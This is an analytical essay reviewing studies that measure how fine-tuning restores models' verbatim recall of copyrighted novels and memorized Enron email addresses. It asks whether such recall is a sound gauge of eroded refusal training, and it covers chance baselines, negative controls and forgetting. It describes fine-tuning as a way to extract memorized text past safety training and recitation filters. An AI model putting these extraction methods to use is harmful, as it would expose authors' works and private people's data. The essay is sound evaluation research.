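| *Never Let Me Go* | Same author | 8.4 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 12 → 225 |
| *Conversations with Friends* | Same author | 12.4 | 45.1 | 40.5 | 44.3 | 13 → 21 |
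| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* | Same author | 4.2 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 32.8 | 16 → 169 |
| *On Chesil Beach* | Same author | 4.5 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 13 → 33 |

A match of 467 consecutive words from *The Hunger Games* cannot be a coincidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 406 consecutive words of Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, the longest run from any model trained on the same author.

For *Human Acts*, however, GPT-4o's coverage quadrupled while its longest run grew from 13 words to 15. Coverage of *Conversations with Friends* reached 45 percent with no run longer than 21 words. For books like these, most of the increase must consist of short fragments, and a model that has merely learned to write more like a novelist might produce some of those without having memorized the book.

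Short fragments also dominate the averages. In the Murakami experiments, about 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 percent were in runs of at least 50. For models trained on the same author, the figures were about 90 percent and 1.7 percent. Multiplying these shares by the average coverage, we get roughly 3 percent of a typical book reproduced in runs of at least 50 words in the Murakami group, and well under 1 percent in the same-author group. That is much less than "half the book", but still a big change for GPT-4o, which had never copied more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning.

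Models often responded to the summary of one excerpt by reciting a different part of the same book, which is further evidence of memory. Such passages made up 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's runs longer than 20 words, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's. One passage in Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A summary can reveal some of the wording of its own excerpt, but it is hard to see how it could supply long stretches of another. The recited passages were usually related in content to the summary, so the summaries seem to have acted as reminders.

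Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these figures about each model's safety training. Because testing is expensive, GPT-4o was the only model that Liu and colleagues fully tested before fine-tuning. A preliminary experiment suggested that aligned Gemini and DeepSeek behave in the same way, but the increases reported for those two models are measured against GPT-4o's results. The main experiment also did not test a base model for any of the three. Coverage of 92 percent for *Coraline* leaves little room for more, but 25 percent for *Human Acts* could be everything GPT-4o memorized of that book or a small part of it.

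Gemini also has a filter. For some books, including *Fifty Shades of Grey*, Google's service sometimes returned an empty response with a note that named the book and said the service had stopped because of recitation. Fine-tuned Gemini covered 53 percent of *Fifty Shades of Grey* and fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 79 percent. The filter may account for part of the difference.

The three models could recite mostly the same books. The correlation between any two models' coverage scores was at least 0.90, and the scores themselves were usually similar. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies trained on much the same text, which seems right. But the similarity makes the proposed gauge harder to interpret. The companies' different safety training methods may have produced protections that fine-tuning weakened to about the same extent. Or the score after fine-tuning may mainly reflect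 what was in the pretraining data, with differences in safety training barely affecting it. We would need the base models' scores to distinguish these explanations.

### Which training text brings the books back

The fine-tuning data in these experiments were mostly copyrighted novels, so the effect might have been specific to that kind of text. To check, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two other kinds of text and then tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

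Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels increased recall about as much as training on Murakami's. The researchers also trained on 5,736 machine-written stories attributed to an invented author, matching the number of examples in the Murakami set. This increased coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* only marginally and produced almost no long runs. In a conference abstract, Liu and colleagues call this "near-zero extraction", which is fair for long runs but a bit strong for coverage.

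Their explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the machine-written stories were not. On this view, training on familiar text restores the model's access to what it has stored. The ChatGPT experiment fits this explanation, because recitation there also increased most when the fine-tuning examples were text the model had already memorized, and much less when they were documents from a general collection.

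Familiarity may matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Machine-written stories are new to the model, but they also differ in style from Woolf's novels and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which are all literary prose written by humans. A better control would be human-written novels that no model had seen, perhaps unpublished ones. If training on those brought back as much text as training on Woolf did, the style of the training data would be the better explanation. The test also used only one book, and a very famous one.

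Whichever explanation is correct, recall may be an unreliable gauge of safety training. One model was trained on machine-written stories and the other on Murakami, with the same number of examples in the same format. Someone who looked only at the recall scores would conclude that the first model's safety training was nearly intact and that the Murakami model had lost most of its own. Yet the researchers didn't test either model on harmful requests. Liu and colleagues note that Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals. The machine-written stories might therefore have weakened refusals without restoring recall of any books, in which case the recall scores would not have shown the damage.

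Recall could also overstate how shallow refusal training is if training on Murakami taught the models to draw on memorized fiction but did not change their refusals of harmful requests.

### Llama 3.1 405B before and after

Llama 3.1 405B provides the most useful comparison in either study because Meta released the weights of both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Liu and colleagues could therefore test the same books on both versions, and on the instruction-tuned version after further training on Murakami.

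| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Book coverage |
|---|---|
| Base | up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The ranges cover different books, and the 92 percent is the base model's best result, so one can't directly subtract one row from another. Still, the lowest score after fine-tuning is twice the highest score before it. The base model also produced a memorized stretch of 2,680 words. Two French novels showed the same pattern even though the Murakami text was in English, which makes it harder to argue that the model had merely picked up phrases from its new training data.

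This is strong evidence that Meta's instruction tuning and safety training left the books in the weights. The base model could recite them, the instruction-tuned model mostly didn't, and a few thousand excerpts from another author's novels can't have taught it the missing text. The base model's recall was measured for Llama but has to be inferred for GPT-4o.

But Meta's training between the first two versions covered much more than refusals, so it is unclear which part stopped the recitation. Finding out would require a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. If that version already reproduced only 10 to 25 percent of the books, refusal training would have had almost nothing to do with the drop, and the later recovery would be almost no evidence about the loss of refusal training.

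Another missing comparison is the base model after the same training on Murakami. That training might make any model recite more, even one with no safety training to lose, and GPT-3.5's jump to 16.87 percent is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If the base model's coverage of a book rose from, say, 60 to 75 percent, then some of the instruction-tuned model's increase would come from practice at the task, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to lost safety training.

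The text that the model still doesn't recall is also hard to interpret. The shortfall could be safety training that survived, which is how a supporter of the gauge would read it. But fine-tuning on Murakami could also pull the model away from other authors' wording, or instruction tuning may have erased a little of the stored text. All three would look the same in the score.

Llama 2 70B regained at most about a third of its base model's recitation, while Llama 3.1 405B seems to have regained most of it. Differences between the two tests could alone produce a gap of this size, so the comparison doesn't establish that the newer model's safety training was shallower. The Llama 2 test used random snippets, one output for each and a minimum match of 50 tokens, whereas the Llama 3.1 test used detailed summaries, a hundred outputs for each and a minimum match of five words.

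## How much of the measured recall is really memory?

After training on Murakami, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5 percent of each test book by another author, counting every matching run of at least five words. In September 2026 A. Feder Cooper, who studies memorization at Yale and Stanford, argued that figures like this one aren't valid evidence of memorization. People involved in copyright lawsuits had contacted him because they wanted to cite such figures.

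Cooper's objections are mostly about short matches. A run of five words can match a book by chance or because the summary in the prompt contains those words. He points out that Liu and colleagues didn't run their procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how often this happens. He accepts that the long runs are real, because a model could hardly produce 200 consecutive words of a novel by rearranging a summary. He also accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorization, and he co-authored the ChatGPT experiment by Nasr and colleagues.

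The current version of the paper, the sixth, includes two estimates of chance matching and a breakdown of coverage by run length. Cooper had criticized the lack of both. The paper doesn't cite his critique, so it isn't a direct reply, but it addresses some of his criticism.

### How much of the text is in long runs

To break down coverage by run length, Liu and colleagues assign each covered word to the longest run that contains it. Multiplying the share of words in each length range by the average coverage gives a rough idea of the score under a stricter minimum run length.

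| Minimum run | Trained on Murakami, tested on other authors | Trained and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 48.5% | 35.2% |
| 10 words | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| 20 words | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 50 words | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Raising the minimum match length from five words to ten removes about three quarters of the coverage in the Murakami experiments and nine tenths in the others. Liu and colleagues cite runs of more than 50 words to argue that their coverage doesn't come from short generic matches. This is weak evidence, because those runs contain only 5.6 percent of the covered words.

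The long runs are also concentrated in a few books. GPT-4o's runs of at least 50 words cover 68.9 percent of *Coraline*, 43.6 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, and 24.1 percent of *Sapiens*. Gemini's cover 41.6 percent of *Sapiens*. By the same rough arithmetic, these five results account for about half of the long-run coverage across all 153 combinations of book and model, so coverage of the typical book is much less than 2.7 percent.

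The long runs almost certainly come from memory. Liu and colleagues looked up the 50 longest runs from each book in two collections of web text, which together contain more than eight trillion tokens. About 61 percent of the runs, and about 90 percent of those longer than 150 words, didn't appear there word for word, so these are clearly not stock phrases. When the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13 percent of the runs over 150 words were still missing, so the models may have memorized many of these passages from websites rather than from copies of the books.

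Counting only the long runs would miss a lot of memorized text. If a model recites a whole page but changes every tenth word, its longest run is nine words, and it scores zero under a 50-word minimum. Some of the short runs are probably pieces of imperfect recitation like this. Cooper allows that short matches could together support a valid claim about memorization if researchers compare them with matches to text the model can't have memorized.

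### Chance matches

Cooper found that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no output copied more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was supposed to write. For example, fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 47 percent of John Grisham's *The Client*, and its longest copied run was 20 words. All three models covered between 25 and 28 percent of Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* with no copied run longer than 19 words.

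The count of long runs leaves out text that a model recites from other parts of the book, though coverage includes it, so some of the 24 cases may contain longer runs. For *On Beauty*, they can't be much longer, because the longest unbroken stretch that any model covered was 38 words, even with all of its outputs combined.

To estimate how much coverage to expect when there is nothing to remember, Liu and colleagues paired each of the 30 test books from the same-author experiment with three unrelated books chosen at random. On average, matching runs from the unrelated book itself covered 0.90 percent of the test book, while matching runs from the fine-tuned models' outputs for the unrelated book covered 11.10 percent. The outputs contain about a hundred times as much text as the book, which probably explains most of the increase.

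The higher figure is the relevant one, because it comes from the same models and the same number of outputs as the main results. Subtracting it from the same-author average of 35.24 percent leaves about 24 percent. That is slightly too harsh, because a model may also have memorized some of the words that match by chance. If chance and memory overlap at random, the share *m* that comes from memory satisfies

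1 − (1 − 0.111)(1 − *m*) = 0.352,

which gives an *m* of about 27 percent. On these figures, chance explains between a quarter and a third of the average score. Most of the score remains, so generic phrases alone can't account for it.

The chance floor varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 4.41 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of unrelated pairs would score above 20 percent. Fine-tuned GPT-4o's 19.6 percent coverage of *On Chesil Beach* is therefore not very convincing evidence of memory by itself. The 33-word run it copied from that book is much better evidence.

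The new estimate also affects the scores from before fine-tuning. Aligned GPT-4o covered an average of 7.0 percent of these 30 books when it was given summaries of the books themselves. The fine-tuned models covered 11.1 percent of books unrelated to the summaries they were given. The comparison isn't exact, because the second figure averages three models, but fine-tuning seems to increase matching even when no memory is involved, presumably because the models start to write more like published authors. Aligned GPT-4o began its version of *Coraline* by describing "a world where shadows play tricks on the mind", and prose like that won't match many novels by chance.

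A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a separate chance floor for each version of the model. Liu and colleagues report one only for the fine-tuned versions. The floor for an aligned model is probably lower, but without measuring it we can't say whether any of aligned GPT-4o's 7 percent is memorized text. The same is true of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B's lowest score, 10.5 percent.

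### Words supplied by the summary

Cooper illustrates his second objection with an invented piece of *Lord of the Rings* fan fiction. The summary in the prompt mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and their decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match eight consecutive words of the imagined book. The scoring program removes none of them, because no five of these words appear in a row in the summary. The sentence therefore counts as recall, even though the model could have assembled it from the prompt.

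The real summaries supply plenty of material for this, because they name the characters and follow the order of the original sentences.

The new chance floor doesn't test for prompt leakage, because the outputs it uses came from summaries of a different book. A model asked to expand the plot of *Atonement* is unlikely to mention the characters in *Pachinko*. Its matches with *Pachinko* show how often common phrases coincide, but not how often a summary of *Pachinko* would lead a model to Min Jin Lee's wording if it hadn't memorized the book.

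Aligned GPT-4o received the same kind of summaries and still covered only about 7 percent of the average book, which is one reason to doubt that leakage from them explains much. But Cooper suggests that training on literary prose could make a model better at turning a detailed summary back into the wording of a real book. Leakage would then be small before fine-tuning and larger afterwards, and some of the increase in the score would come from better reconstruction.

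Fuller summaries also didn't lead to noticeably longer matches. Liu and colleagues measured a summary's overlap with its excerpt in four ways, and the strongest correlation with the longest match was 0.08, which explains less than 1 percent of the variation. Leakage is therefore an unlikely source of the long runs, and Cooper doesn't claim that it causes them. For short runs, the check is weak not only because it uses the longest match, but also because it could miss leakage that affects all excerpts similarly. If nearly every summary supplies enough words to complete a few short phrases, every excerpt's score rises by a similar amount, which would hardly affect a correlation across excerpts. A better test would be to summarize the same excerpts in several ways, such as with and without the names, and see whether coverage changes.

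Agreement between the models doesn't settle how much of the recall is memory either. Liu and colleagues compared which words of each book the models reproduced, and found that any two models agreed 90 to 97 percent as much as a model agrees with itself. Shared training data is a reasonable explanation for agreement on passages hundreds of words long. But all three models also received the same summaries, which could have led them to the same short phrases whether or not they had memorized the book.

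Cooper found another possible source of leakage in the published code. GPT-4o had an extra instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave nothing out, and the other two models apparently didn't. This doesn't seem to have inflated GPT-4o's scores much, although the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Any advantage should be clearest on books that the models recite very little of, but GPT-4o covered 25.3 percent of *On Beauty*, compared with 28.0 percent for Gemini and 27.4 percent for DeepSeek. It also had the lowest coverage of *Human Acts* and of Jonathan Franzen's *The Corrections*.

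### More coverage without longer runs

The experiment with machine-written stories is the clearest example of coverage rising without longer runs. Fine-tuning on the stories raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 percent but left its longest run at 18 words. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels had raised them to 72.3 percent and 425 words.

The machine-written stories produced about a fifth of the increase in coverage that Murakami's novels did, and no increase in the longest run. Cooper objects to calling this result "near-zero extraction", because a score of 19.4 percent can't mean almost nothing in a control and a fifth of a book in the main experiment. The abstract of the current version makes the milder claim that synthetic text leads to far less extraction.

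The extra 13 percentage points could still be real recall. GPT-4o clearly memorized much of *The Handmaid's Tale*, and training on any stories might bring out fragments of it. After training on the machine-written stories, the other two models produced some long runs, up to 64 words for Gemini and 90 for DeepSeek, according to Cooper. We can't tell whether the stories caused this without full scores for these two models from before fine-tuning. However, a simpler explanation for GPT-4o is that it learned to write plainer narrative prose, which matches novels more often.

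The lowest scores in the main experiments also suggest that some of the measured recall may not be memory. Every fine-tuned model covered at least 19.6 percent of each of the 81 books, even though some books produced hardly any long runs. The models may have memorized a little of every book, which is possible because 80 of the 81 appear in pirated collections of the kind that AI companies have used for training. Or a fine-tuned model may cover about 20 percent of any novel when given a detailed summary of it. If the second explanation is right, only about 15 percentage points of the same-author average of 35 percent can be attributed to memory.

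### A control with unseen books

Deciding between these explanations requires a negative control, meaning a run of the whole procedure on text the model can't have memorized. Cooper and colleagues give an example in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. Earlier researchers had tested for memorization by searching automatically for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the search succeeds for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also succeeds for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, years after the model was trained. Success in this test is therefore no evidence that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

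The study of 200 books included two kinds of negative control. Cooper and colleagues first tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, and found matches in only four small areas, which didn't seem to be false positives. They also tested models trained on Books3 with books published later. One passage turned up by chance, but with a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below their cut-off. These results support using long exact continuations to measure memory. They don't provide a chance baseline for five-word matches pooled over a hundred outputs, and the prompts in these tests contained no summaries.

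Calibrating a test on unseen text can reverse its results. In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, the raw extraction rate was ten times higher for 10-token continuations than for 50-token ones. Cooper and colleagues then set a separate cut-off for each length, so that only about one unseen passage in a thousand would pass, and subtracted the remaining false positives. They could then identify 2.64 percent of the training passages as memorized from 50-token continuations, but only 1.06 percent from 10-token ones. Short continuations are often so predictable that even a high probability is weak evidence of memory.

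For the fine-tuning experiments, researchers would need books that came out after the models were trained, preferably by the same authors. One suitable pair is *The Hunger Games*, which is among the 81 test books, and *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel from the same series. Cooper and colleagues have already used this pair to test Llama 3.1. Researchers could summarize the newer novel in the same way and give the summaries to GPT-4o before and after training on Murakami. If coverage of the new book rose from 7 to 20 percent, an increase of about that size for *The Hunger Games* would not be evidence of memory, but the rest of the increase, up to 79 percent, would be.

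A book that wasn't in the training data can still contain text that was. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which any large model has probably memorized, so Cooper and colleagues had to remove the quotations. A sequel can also repeat names and phrases from earlier books. If researchers overlook such passages, they set the floor too high and underestimate memorization, which is the more cautious error. Comparison with a well-matched unseen book can also reveal little or no sign of memorization. Llama's training data included *Killer Instinct*, but the book's scores were almost indistinguishable from those of the newer book by the same author, and only one passage exceeded the cut-off.

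A single unseen book would already be informative, but a claim about a particular score needs more. Cooper and colleagues propose a test for individual passages that could also be used for whole books. Score *N* unseen texts, count how many score at least as high as the text in question, and calculate

(1 + that number) / (*N* + 1).

The p-value is small only if very few unseen texts score as high as the test book. With 19 unseen books, a test book that scores higher than all of them gets a p-value of 1/20. If the unseen books are comparable to the test book, a book the model hasn't memorized would score higher than all of them at most 5 percent of the time. With fewer than 19, no score could meet that standard. Cooper estimates that the outputs for all 81 books cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o, so 19 more books would add less than $3,000.

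Without such a control, estimates of how much the models memorized are very uncertain. In the Murakami experiments, runs of at least 50 words show that the models memorized at least about 3 percent of the average book. If the chance floor of 11 percent also holds for those books and the summaries contributed nothing to the measured recall, the figure is about 40 percent. For models trained and tested on the same author, the range is 0.6 to 27 percent.

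## Does the rate track refusal, or something else?

An aligned model may fail to recite a book it has memorized because it refuses, but at least four other causes could produce the same low score. A rise in the score after later training is evidence about refusals only if refusals were keeping it low.

### Why an aligned model doesn't recite

Recall is an odd way to measure refusal, even though refusal is the most obvious reason for a model not to reproduce its training text. Researchers who measure recall rarely ask for the text directly. They give the model a summary or the opening of a passage, so it has little reason to refuse.

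A model may also fail to recite because it has learned to converse. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on conversations in which they play only the assistant, according to its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the models should behave. Later training can undo this habit, as it did in the ChatGPT experiment, without necessarily affecting refusals.

A model may do exactly what the user asks and still use its own words. Liu and colleagues gave aligned GPT-4o a summary of the opening of Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, in which Marianne offers Connell some chocolate spread. In the novel she holds out the open jar. GPT-4o had her put the spread on a slice of bread, in a kitchen with afternoon light "filtering through". This doesn't look like a refusal. A likely explanation is that chat training had given the model a polished style of its own, which made Rooney's plain sentences less probable.

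Developers can also train a model against recitation directly. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, looked for passages that a model had memorized by testing it on a million web documents. They kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully and had another model paraphrase each one. They then trained the original model to prefer the paraphrases, using the loss

−log σ(β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] − β log[π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)]).

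Here *x* is the memorized passage and *y* is its paraphrase. The model gives a text probability π₀ before this training and π during it. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the original, and no part of it rewards the model for declining a request.

ParaPO worked well on passages that weren't in the training set. It reduced the share of book snippets that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued closely enough to count as extracted from 15.6 to 1.6 percent. For web text, the rate fell from 33.4 to 21.6 percent. The model also became much worse at quoting on request. Its success rate at reciting the openings of public-domain books and poems fell from 26.5 to 1.5 percent.

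ParaPO mainly reduces long matches. In stories by Tulu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, ParaPO cut the share of 11-word sequences that also appear in a large collection of web text from 7.5 to 3.8 percent. The share of five-word sequences stayed at about 97 percent, since almost any five ordinary words occur somewhere in a collection that large. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from the source text once it has reproduced a long stretch. If so, a measure that counts five-word matches could miss much of the effect.

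Finally, a filter outside the model can block the model's output, as Google's did for some of the test books. Fine-tuned Gemini still covered 85 percent of *Sapiens*, one of those books, so the filter evidently let a lot through. A company can adjust such a filter at any time, which will change the recall score even though the weights are the same.

### How much of the drop is due to refusals?

Chen and colleagues also measured how ordinary instruction tuning affects recall. Their results come close to the comparison missing for Llama 3.1 405B, which requires a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

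| Llama 3.1 8B | Book snippets extracted | Web snippets extracted | Quotations recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.0% | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| After training on example answers | 1.8% | 22.1% | 30.0% |
| After the full Tulu 3 training | 1.2% | 19.9% | 28.0% |

Training on example answers alone cut recitation from books by almost 90%, but the model became slightly better at reciting famous passages on request. If it had forgotten its training text, or had learned to withhold it generally, both figures should have fallen. The results fit better with the model having lost the habit of continuing a snippet just because someone supplied one.

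The comparison has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues don't separate the effect of any training examples that teach refusals from the effect of the rest. The quotations also come from public-domain works, so even strict copyright protection wouldn't require a model to withhold them. Still, the results make it doubtful that refusal training accounts for most of the difference between a base model and a chat model.

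In another version of ParaPO, the researchers trained Tulu 3 8B to follow an instruction that either allowed or forbade copying. Switching from the first to the second lowered the share of web snippets the model reproduced from 16.1 to 7.6 percent, and the share of quotations it recalled from 27.5 to 10.5 percent. The weights were identical, so the text was still in the model when it scored lower. An instruction that the user never sees could therefore halve the extraction rate, and a researcher comparing two chat products might mistake that for a difference in safety training.

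### What developers say they train for

OpenAI is training its models to follow the Model Spec but acknowledges that its released models don't fully do so yet. The document has included a rule about creators' rights since 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the original wording, which requires the assistant to respect creators and their intellectual property "while striving to be helpful to users". OpenAI's examples were requests for song lyrics and the text of a paywalled article.

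A model can follow this rule without refusing, by summarizing the article a user asks for or writing a new scene in a novelist's style. The 2025 version also allows either "refusal or safe completion" for harmful instructions. So aligned GPT-4o's florid version of *Normal People* may be what OpenAI intended its training to produce.

The rule on respecting creators is also separate from the rules on dangerous information. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version listed it alongside privacy, extremism and hateful content. A company can train more heavily for some of these rules than for others, so some may survive later training better than others.

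OpenAI revises the document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes August 2026 changes concerning teenagers, false premises and several other matters, but none concerning copyright. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another revision in October.

In a copyright filing, Anthropic (2023) said it had taken "significant steps" to prevent people from using its model Claude to produce infringing text. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and say the document plays a crucial role in training.

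Statements like these are useful evidence of what companies want, but an outsider can't use them to work out how much of a low extraction rate comes from refusal training, a conversational habit or a filter. Only the developer could easily find out, by testing the same passages on versions of the model from before and after each stage.

### When recall rises and refusals don't change

The clearest evidence that recall and refusal can vary independently comes from *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026), which found that three chat models trained to answer factual questions also became better at recalling email addresses they had memorized in pretraining.

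The addresses belonged to employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during a US government investigation. Many follow an obvious pattern, such as a first name and surname separated by a dot, so a model could guess them. Zhang and Mireshghallah kept only 200 addresses that didn't match any of several standard patterns.

The training data consisted of 1,052 short questions, mostly about obscure people and things, with answers from Wikipedia. It contained no email addresses. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each question several times and earned the highest reward for attempts that contained the correct answer. Before and after this training, the researchers gave each model a person's name and checked whether it produced the right email address. They also asked it to list any Enron addresses it knew.

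| Model | Recall of named people's addresses | Real addresses listed | Refusals when asked for an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.33% → 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.88% → 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.78% → 8.78% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 went from recalling 31 of the 200 addresses to recalling 74, while its refusal rate did not change. Anyone using recall to measure refusal training would have concluded that DeepSeek had lost a lot of it, even though its refusals of these questions showed no loss.

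Refusals became less common in the two Qwen models, but most of the increase in recall must have come from more accurate answers. Qwen3.5 answered 87.1 percent of the time before training and 92.7 percent afterwards. If its answers had been no more accurate than before, recall would have risen from 0.050 to only about 0.053, but it reached 0.135. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.005 to about 0.007, but recall reached 0.050. These estimates are rough because the models had several attempts at each address.

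To test whether the models remembered the addresses or had just become more willing to guess, Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 employees with addresses that don't appear in the Enron emails. The models didn't produce any of the invented addresses at any point in training. With 100 cases, a true rate of correct guesses above about 3 percent is unlikely, so DeepSeek's increase of 21.5 percentage points is far too large to come from guessing of this kind.

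The invented addresses in the control were nearly impossible to guess, because each combined part of a name with a two-digit number. Some of the real addresses may follow an unusual but guessable pattern, for example with a nickname or a middle initial, so invented addresses that copied those patterns would have been a fairer comparison. The lists of addresses provide some reassurance. If DeepSeek had merely started guessing more after training, its lists should have become less accurate, but 82.0 percent of the addresses it listed were genuine before training and 82.2 percent afterwards.

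The refusal figures are less reliable than the recall figures. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a fixed set of phrases, such as "I cannot", so a vague reply without any of those phrases would count as an answer. Training that rewards correct answers might well replace vague replies with specific ones. Recall would rise partly because the model had become less evasive, even if the measured refusal rate stayed the same. The researchers also tested refusals only on questions about addresses, so their results don't show whether the models would still have refused to help with a crime.

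The reported results also come from the point in training when each model's recall was highest, which exaggerates the typical effect. The increase was largest in the largest model, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. A test of general knowledge and reasoning showed no sustained decline, but it had only 60 questions and could easily have missed a small decline.

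The experiment's biggest limitation for a gauge based on books is that email addresses are very short. Recalling one is more like recalling a birthday than reciting a page of a novel, which requires getting hundreds of words right in a row, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning on facts would bring back long passages. It does show that training can improve a model's access to what it has memorized without making it refuse less, and anyone using recall to measure refusal training has to rule out that explanation.

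### When recall falls with no refusals to lose

Later training can also make a model recite less. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, studied StarCoder2, a family of open code-writing models. These models had only been pretrained, with no refusal training, so any change in recall must have another cause.

The researchers took 1,000 samples of Java code from the pretraining data, gave each model the first part of each one, and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 new Java files and repeated the test.

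| Model | Before fine-tuning | After one pass through the new files | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 45.5% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

Salerno and colleagues describe the largest model as losing 30 percent of the extractable samples, but 30 is the fall in percentage points, from 45.5 to 15.5 percent. The model lost about two thirds of what it could recite at the start. The smaller models lost slightly more.

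If fine-tuning also made a chat model lose access to memorized text, it could completely hide a loss of refusals. A model that has lost access to two thirds of its memorized text must become three times as likely to recite the rest just to keep its extraction rate constant. A chat model fine-tuned to write code might therefore lose much of its refusal training and still recite less than before.

The size of the loss also depends on the type of text. Salerno and colleagues found that the largest model could recite 94 software licences before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, a drop of 84 percent. For ordinary program code the drop was 54 percent, from 136 samples to 62. Recall of licences may have fallen more because the fine-tuning files came from projects with different licences from those in the pretraining data. Given the start of a licence, the model may now continue with one of the new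 ones. If so, the old licences could still be in the weights, but the model has become more likely to produce the new wording.

Other research supports the idea that a steep drop in recall needn't mean the memory is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) taught small models two sets of made-up facts, then fine-tuned them on new facts that resembled only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed and then recovered, although the models never saw those facts again, so the facts must have survived in the weights. With further training, a slower and more lasting loss set in. When the new facts resembled both original sets, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

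Something similar may have happened with the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model. Its extraction rate fell to 1.5 percent after one pass through the new files and returned to 11.0 percent after the second. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the model was still adjusting to unfamiliar data. They also note that this size of StarCoder2 generally performs oddly, so it would be unwise to rely too much on its results.

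Still, a temporary collapse in recall would make the proposed gauge unreliable. If a researcher measures a model's recall just after it collapses early in a fine-tuning run, and again at the end once it has recovered, the rise will look like safety training wearing off, even if the model never had any.

Developers can also reduce forgetting, sometimes without thinking about recitation. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data into later training greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models, and that text generated by the model itself works equally well if the original data isn't available. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same chat model for the same purpose and get very different recall scores because only one of them mixed in pretraining data.

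Deliberately deleting memorized text also lowers the score. Chen and colleagues tried two unlearning methods on the books in their test, and Llama 3.1 8B's extraction rate for those books fell from 15.6 percent to 0.4 percent or less. Its rate for web text fell only from 33.4 to about 28 percent. A developer who knew which books a recall test used could get an almost perfect score by deleting those books, however shallow the model's refusal training was.

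### Does familiar text reopen the memory?

Some kinds of later training raise recall and others lower it. Liu and colleagues think the difference depends on overlap with the pretraining data, because training on Virginia Woolf's novels restored recall of *The Handmaid's Tale* and training on machine-written stories mostly didn't. They cite *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) as showing that pretraining data reactivates a model's earlier knowledge.

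Kotha and Liang studied a somewhat different question, which was how to teach a model a new subject from very little data. They pretrained small models on ordinary web text and then fine-tuned them on mathematics, computer code or examples of following instructions. In some runs they mixed more web text into the fine-tuning data, and surprisingly, this helped the models learn the new subject. In the best case, a model without the added web text would have needed 1.87 times as much data on the subject to do equally well.

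The method also helped larger models. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to navigate websites and to answer questions in Basque. Adding general instruction examples improved web navigation accuracy by up to 4.5 percent, and adding general web text improved accuracy on the Basque questions by up to 2 percent.

All of these results measure performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang didn't test whether their models recited more of their pretraining text, and they mostly added fresh text of the same general kind, not passages the model had already seen. They suggest that the added text might help by making the first steps of fine-tuning more stable, or by stopping the model from fitting a small dataset too closely. Neither explanation involves unlocking stored passages. The experiments are compatible with Liu and colleagues' proposal but provide little direct support for it.

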